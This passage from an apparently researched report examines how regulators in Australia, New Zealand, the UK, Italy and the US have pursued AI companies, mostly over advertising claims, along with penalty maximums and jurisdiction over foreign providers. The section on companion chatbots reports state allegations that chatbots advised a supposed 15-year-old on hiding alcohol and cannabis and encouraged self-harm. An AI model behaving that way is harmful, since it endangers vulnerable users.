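The regulators' resources and incentives probably explain more. The ACCC had a significant number of consumer reports, had made the digital economy an enforcement priority and could seek a very large penalty. In New Zealand, the Commission would have had to bring a criminal prosecution to get a fine, with a maximum of NZ$600,000 per offence. A small regulator could reasonably decide that a letter was a better use of its resources. This is partly guesswork, because neither the Commission nor Consumer NZ has published detailed reasons for the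 decision.

New Zealand subscribers benefited from the Australian case, but no court has ruled that Microsoft misled them, and the refund went only to people who responded to the offer.

The British and Italian investigations started much later, partly because Microsoft didn't add Copilot to its plans outside its first group of countries until January 2025, about three months after Australia. The rest of the delay has no obvious cause. The British case may also take longer to produce a penalty because the CMA cites Part 8 of the Enterprise Act 2002, an older procedure under which it has to ask a court for an order. For conduct since April 2025, the CMA can decide cases itself and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

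### The FTC's cases about AI claims

In the United States, most of the FTC's finished AI cases also concern advertising. The agency usually argues that a company made a false claim or one it had no evidence for.

DoNotPay sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's output was as good as a human lawyer's. Under an order that the FTC made final in February 2025, DoNotPay paid US$193,000 and had to tell past subscribers about the service's limits. It was enough that DoNotPay had made the comparison without checking it, so the FTC did not have to find a customer who had lost a case because of a badly drafted document.

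Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate in independent testing on general writing, which is close to what guessing would achieve if half the texts were AI-written. Workado had used a model trained on academic writing and advertised it for much wider use. In 2025 the company agreed to stop making accuracy claims it could not support, but it paid nothing.

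In both cases, the FTC challenged a claim about the AI using evidence about its output. These cases are therefore closer to the chatbot problem than the Microsoft case is, although the FTC still relied on a sentence that a person had written and published.

Other cases involved older kinds of deception. accessiBe paid US$1 million after claiming that its AI tool could make any website meet the main accessibility guidelines for disabled people. In March 2025 the FTC sued Click Profit, which had promised passive income from online shops run with the help of AI. The agency alleged that buyers lost at least US$14 million. In August it sued Air AI, which sold software meant to replace human sales staff and allegedly misled small businesses about how much they would earn and whether they could get refunds. The FTC said some had lost as much as US$250,000. If those allegations are right, the AI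 label helped sell a familiar kind of business-opportunity scheme.

The payments have been modest partly because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of section 5 of the FTC Act, and because the Supreme Court in 2021 removed the method the FTC had most often used to win refunds. An order without a payment still has some force, since a company that breaks it risks a penalty of more than US$50,000 per violation.

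The FTC shows little sign of bringing similar cases over ordinary false answers. It set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, and in its July 2026 draft policy it took the view that hallucination is not in itself a violation.

### Companion chatbots and the states

The FTC has looked at output more closely when children are involved. In January 2025 it sent the Justice Department a complaint alleging that Snapchat's My AI chatbot had put young users at risk. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman a few days later, opposed the referral, and no federal lawsuit appears to have followed.

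In September 2025, under Chairman Andrew Ferguson, the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm to children before and after launch, how they enforce age limits and how they make money from engagement. The orders are part of a study and do not accuse any company of breaking the law. The study gives the FTC access to test results that an injured user would struggle to obtain, and the agency can open cases later if the answers justify them.

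State attorneys general have gone further by suing. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over its My AI chatbot. The state alleged that in one test the chatbot told a supposed 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol and cannabis. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that its chatbots exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. Florida sued OpenAI after the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation in April 2026, citing the shooting at Florida State University.

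States have an advantage over private claimants in these cases. They can enforce their deceptive-practices laws without proving that a chatbot caused a particular person's injury, which has been a difficult issue in the suicide cases. They can also use a chatbot's answers as evidence that what the company told parents about the chatbot's safety was false, so the court does not have to decide whether the company "made" every sentence in the conversation.

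Texas used a similar approach in 2024 against Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general concluded that its figures were probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about how it measured accuracy. To support such a low rate with 95% confidence, a company would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe hallucinations. Pieces sold to hospitals, not consumers, but the same legal theory would work equally well against a chatbot company that advertised an error rate.

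### Which cases turn on output

Customers have sued over AI subscriptions too. In November 2026 a court let a class action proceed over the usage limits Anthropic advertised for its assistant, Claude. The claim is about a feature of the subscription, the amount of use it includes, rather than the accuracy of Claude's answers. Usage is much easier to measure than quality, though the parties may disagree about what the advertising promised.

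| Case | Complaint | Does it turn on output? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 (Australia, UK, Italy) | Price and available plans | No | One lawsuit, two investigations |
| Claude usage limits (class action) | Advertised amount of use | No | Proceeding |
| Click Profit and Air AI (FTC) | Promised earnings | No | FTC lawsuits |
| accessiBe (FTC) | Promise of accessible websites | Partly | US$1 million and an order |
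| DoNotPay (FTC) | Comparison with a lawyer | Partly | US$193,000 and an order |
| Workado (FTC) | Advertised accuracy | Partly | Order without payment |
| Pieces Technologies (Texas) | Advertised hallucination rate | Partly | Settlement without payment |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, NOVA AI (Italy) | Weak warnings about hallucination | Partly | Commitments, no finding of a breach |
| Snap, Character Technologies, OpenAI (US states) | Alleged harm to chatbot users and others | Yes, at least in part | State lawsuits |
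| Aesthetify (German consumer association) | False medical titles | Yes | Injunction, with an appeal allowed |

Most of the finished cases concern claims about AI, and all the payments in the table came from these cases. They include the penalty against Trivago, which was based on the company's own advertising. A consumer association won the clearest victory over a chatbot's false answer. No regulator in the table has yet won a contested judgment of that kind, though the lawsuits by US states could change this.

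Advertising is easier to prosecute than a chatbot's answers. Microsoft sent every subscriber much the same emails, so the ACCC can show them to a judge and estimate the total loss by multiplying the price difference by the number of customers. A chatbot may answer each person differently in a private conversation, and a customer who believes a false answer has no reason to complain.

Many of these claims also remain unproven in court. DoNotPay, accessiBe and Workado agreed to their orders, so no court tested the FTC's reasoning, and another company could still contest it. The states have yet to prove their allegations. A ruling that lets a class action proceed usually means only that the customers would have a valid claim if their version of events were true.

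Output could also do substantial harm even though regulators have brought few cases over it. In New Zealand, the Microsoft affair led to no case, even though a consumer group documented the problem and the company later apologised. A shop chatbot that wrongly refuses $40 refunds would be even harder for a regulator to notice. Some errors never reach a regulator because the business pays the customer as soon as she complains, and the list can't show how often that happens either.

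In its *News and updates* for 19 November 2026, a day after it published its AI guidance, New Zealand's Commerce Commission announced that it would file charges against Air New Zealand for allegedly misleading passengers about their right to compensation for disrupted flights. The charges don't concern AI, but a chatbot that gave passengers the same information would raise much the same question under the Fair Trading Act (FTA).

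### Maximum penalties

When the ACCC sued Microsoft, a company's maximum penalty for each breach was the greater of A$50 million and three times the benefit it had gained. If a court could not determine the benefit, it could instead impose up to 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach. Australia has since raised the A$50 million figure to A$100 million, which is more than 167 times New Zealand's NZ$600,000 after currency conversion. Microsoft sent its emails before the increase, so the old figure should apply to them.

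For a company of Microsoft's size, a maximum penalty of three times the benefit it gained may matter more than the fixed sum. If all 2.7 million customers had renewed for a year at the higher price, they would have paid an extra A$108 million to A$135 million, depending on how many had Family plans. Some of them wanted Copilot, so not all of that money would count as a benefit from misleading customers. But if a third would have chosen a Classic plan, the benefit would be A$36 million to A$45 million, and the maximum penalty would be A$108 million to A$135 million.

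New Zealand's current maximum fine does not depend on how much the company gained. The Family plan rose by NZ$50, so the extra revenue from 12,000 subscribers renewing for one year would cover the largest fine for a single offence. The Commerce Commission can bring several charges, so the total can be higher. The ten highest penalties listed by the law firm Simpson Grierson range from NZ$600,000 to NZ$3,675,000. Only three FTA penalties in five years exceeded NZ$1 million. In *Stronger Fair Trading Act a win for consumers and rule-abiding businesses* (2025), the Commission complained that fines had become a "cost of doing business" for some companies.

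The bill before New Zealand's Parliament would raise the maximum penalty for a company to at least NZ$5 million and take into account the gain from the breach. The maximum for an individual would rise from NZ$200,000 to at least NZ$1 million, according to Buddle Findlay's *Fair Trading Act Reform*. Many cases would also be easier for the Commission to prove. HGM Legal's *Fair Trading Act changes will increase governance risk for business* reports that the new civil penalties would require proof on the balance of probabilities instead of beyond reasonable doubt.

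There is some evidence that higher maximums lead to higher penalties. New Zealand's financial markets law already has the penalties that the bill proposes. Simpson Grierson found that courts imposed 12 penalties above NZ$1 million under that law over the same five years, the largest being NZ$19.5 million. The higher maximum is probably not the whole explanation, because financial firms may also have caused larger losses. A maximum also matters only if a regulator brings a case, and New Zealand's regulator did not bring one over Copilot.

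### Reaching foreign providers

Most large AI providers are based outside New Zealand. The FTA covers a company's conduct abroad if the company carries on business in New Zealand and the conduct relates to supplying goods or services there. The Commission's litigation against Viagogo, a Swiss website that resells event tickets, is the best guide to how this works in practice.

The Commission began the case against Viagogo in 2018 over alleged misrepresentations to ticket buyers. Serving court papers on a Swiss company is slow, so the Commission asked for an injunction to stop the alleged misrepresentations in the meantime. Viagogo argued that New Zealand courts had no jurisdiction until the Commission had served the papers. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and the two sides then agreed on an interim arrangement, according to DLA Piper (2024).

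Viagogo continued to dispute jurisdiction until March 2020, when it conceded the point a day before the hearing on it. HGM Legal's *Latest update on the Viagogo case* (2020) describes this as unsurprising, because Viagogo sold tickets to New Zealand events in New Zealand dollars and aimed emails and search advertisements at local customers. An AI company that charges in New Zealand dollars and advertises there would have the same difficulty disputing jurisdiction. A company that offers a free chatbot from abroad, with no local prices or marketing, would have a better argument that it does not carry on business in the country.

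In March 2024 the High Court of New Zealand ruled for the Commerce Commission against Viagogo. The ruling required Viagogo to be upfront with customers and to give them a fairer way to settle disputes, according to the Commission's *Legal victory over Viagogo an important win for Kiwi consumers*. *Commerce Commission v Viagogo High Court Judgment 28 March 2024* (2024) discusses at length evidence that consumers were dissatisfied, some of it from their messages to the Commission. That is a practical reason to report a chatbot's false answer even if the regulator can't help with the individual claim.

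The court also held that a term sending all disputes to the courts of Geneva was unfair, DLA Piper reports. Few people would sue abroad over a concert ticket, and even fewer over a $30 AI subscription. The ruling should help the Commission challenge similar terms in AI contracts, such as DeepSeek's choice of Chinese law, though a court would still consider each contract separately.

The Court of Appeal dismissed Viagogo's appeal in November 2026, the Commerce Commission announced. The case had taken about eight years. A final judgment that slow would do little about a chatbot whose provider replaces the model several times a year. The early ruling on injunctions is more useful, because it lets the Commission ask a court to stop a foreign company's misleading conduct before the Commission has finished serving the papers.

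Australia acted faster against Viagogo. A court there imposed a A$7 million penalty for misleading claims made "on an industrial scale", and the company lost its appeal in 2022, according to Bell Gully's *That's the ticket*. In November 2026 the CMA (2026) provisionally found that Viagogo had also failed to show British customers the full price upfront.

Winning a case also does not guarantee payment, because courts generally won't enforce a foreign country's criminal fines. A large AI company would probably pay to keep trading, but the maker of a small companion app might have no staff or property in New Zealand and little to lose by ignoring the fine.

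A local subsidiary makes enforcement easier, but the company may deny that the subsidiary is responsible. According to Maddocks, Microsoft argues in the Copilot case that its Australian subsidiary is only a reseller and should not be liable for emails its American parent prepared. The ACCC says the subsidiary adopted those emails when it sold the subscriptions. The regulator sued both companies, so it could still win against the parent if the court accepts Microsoft's argument.
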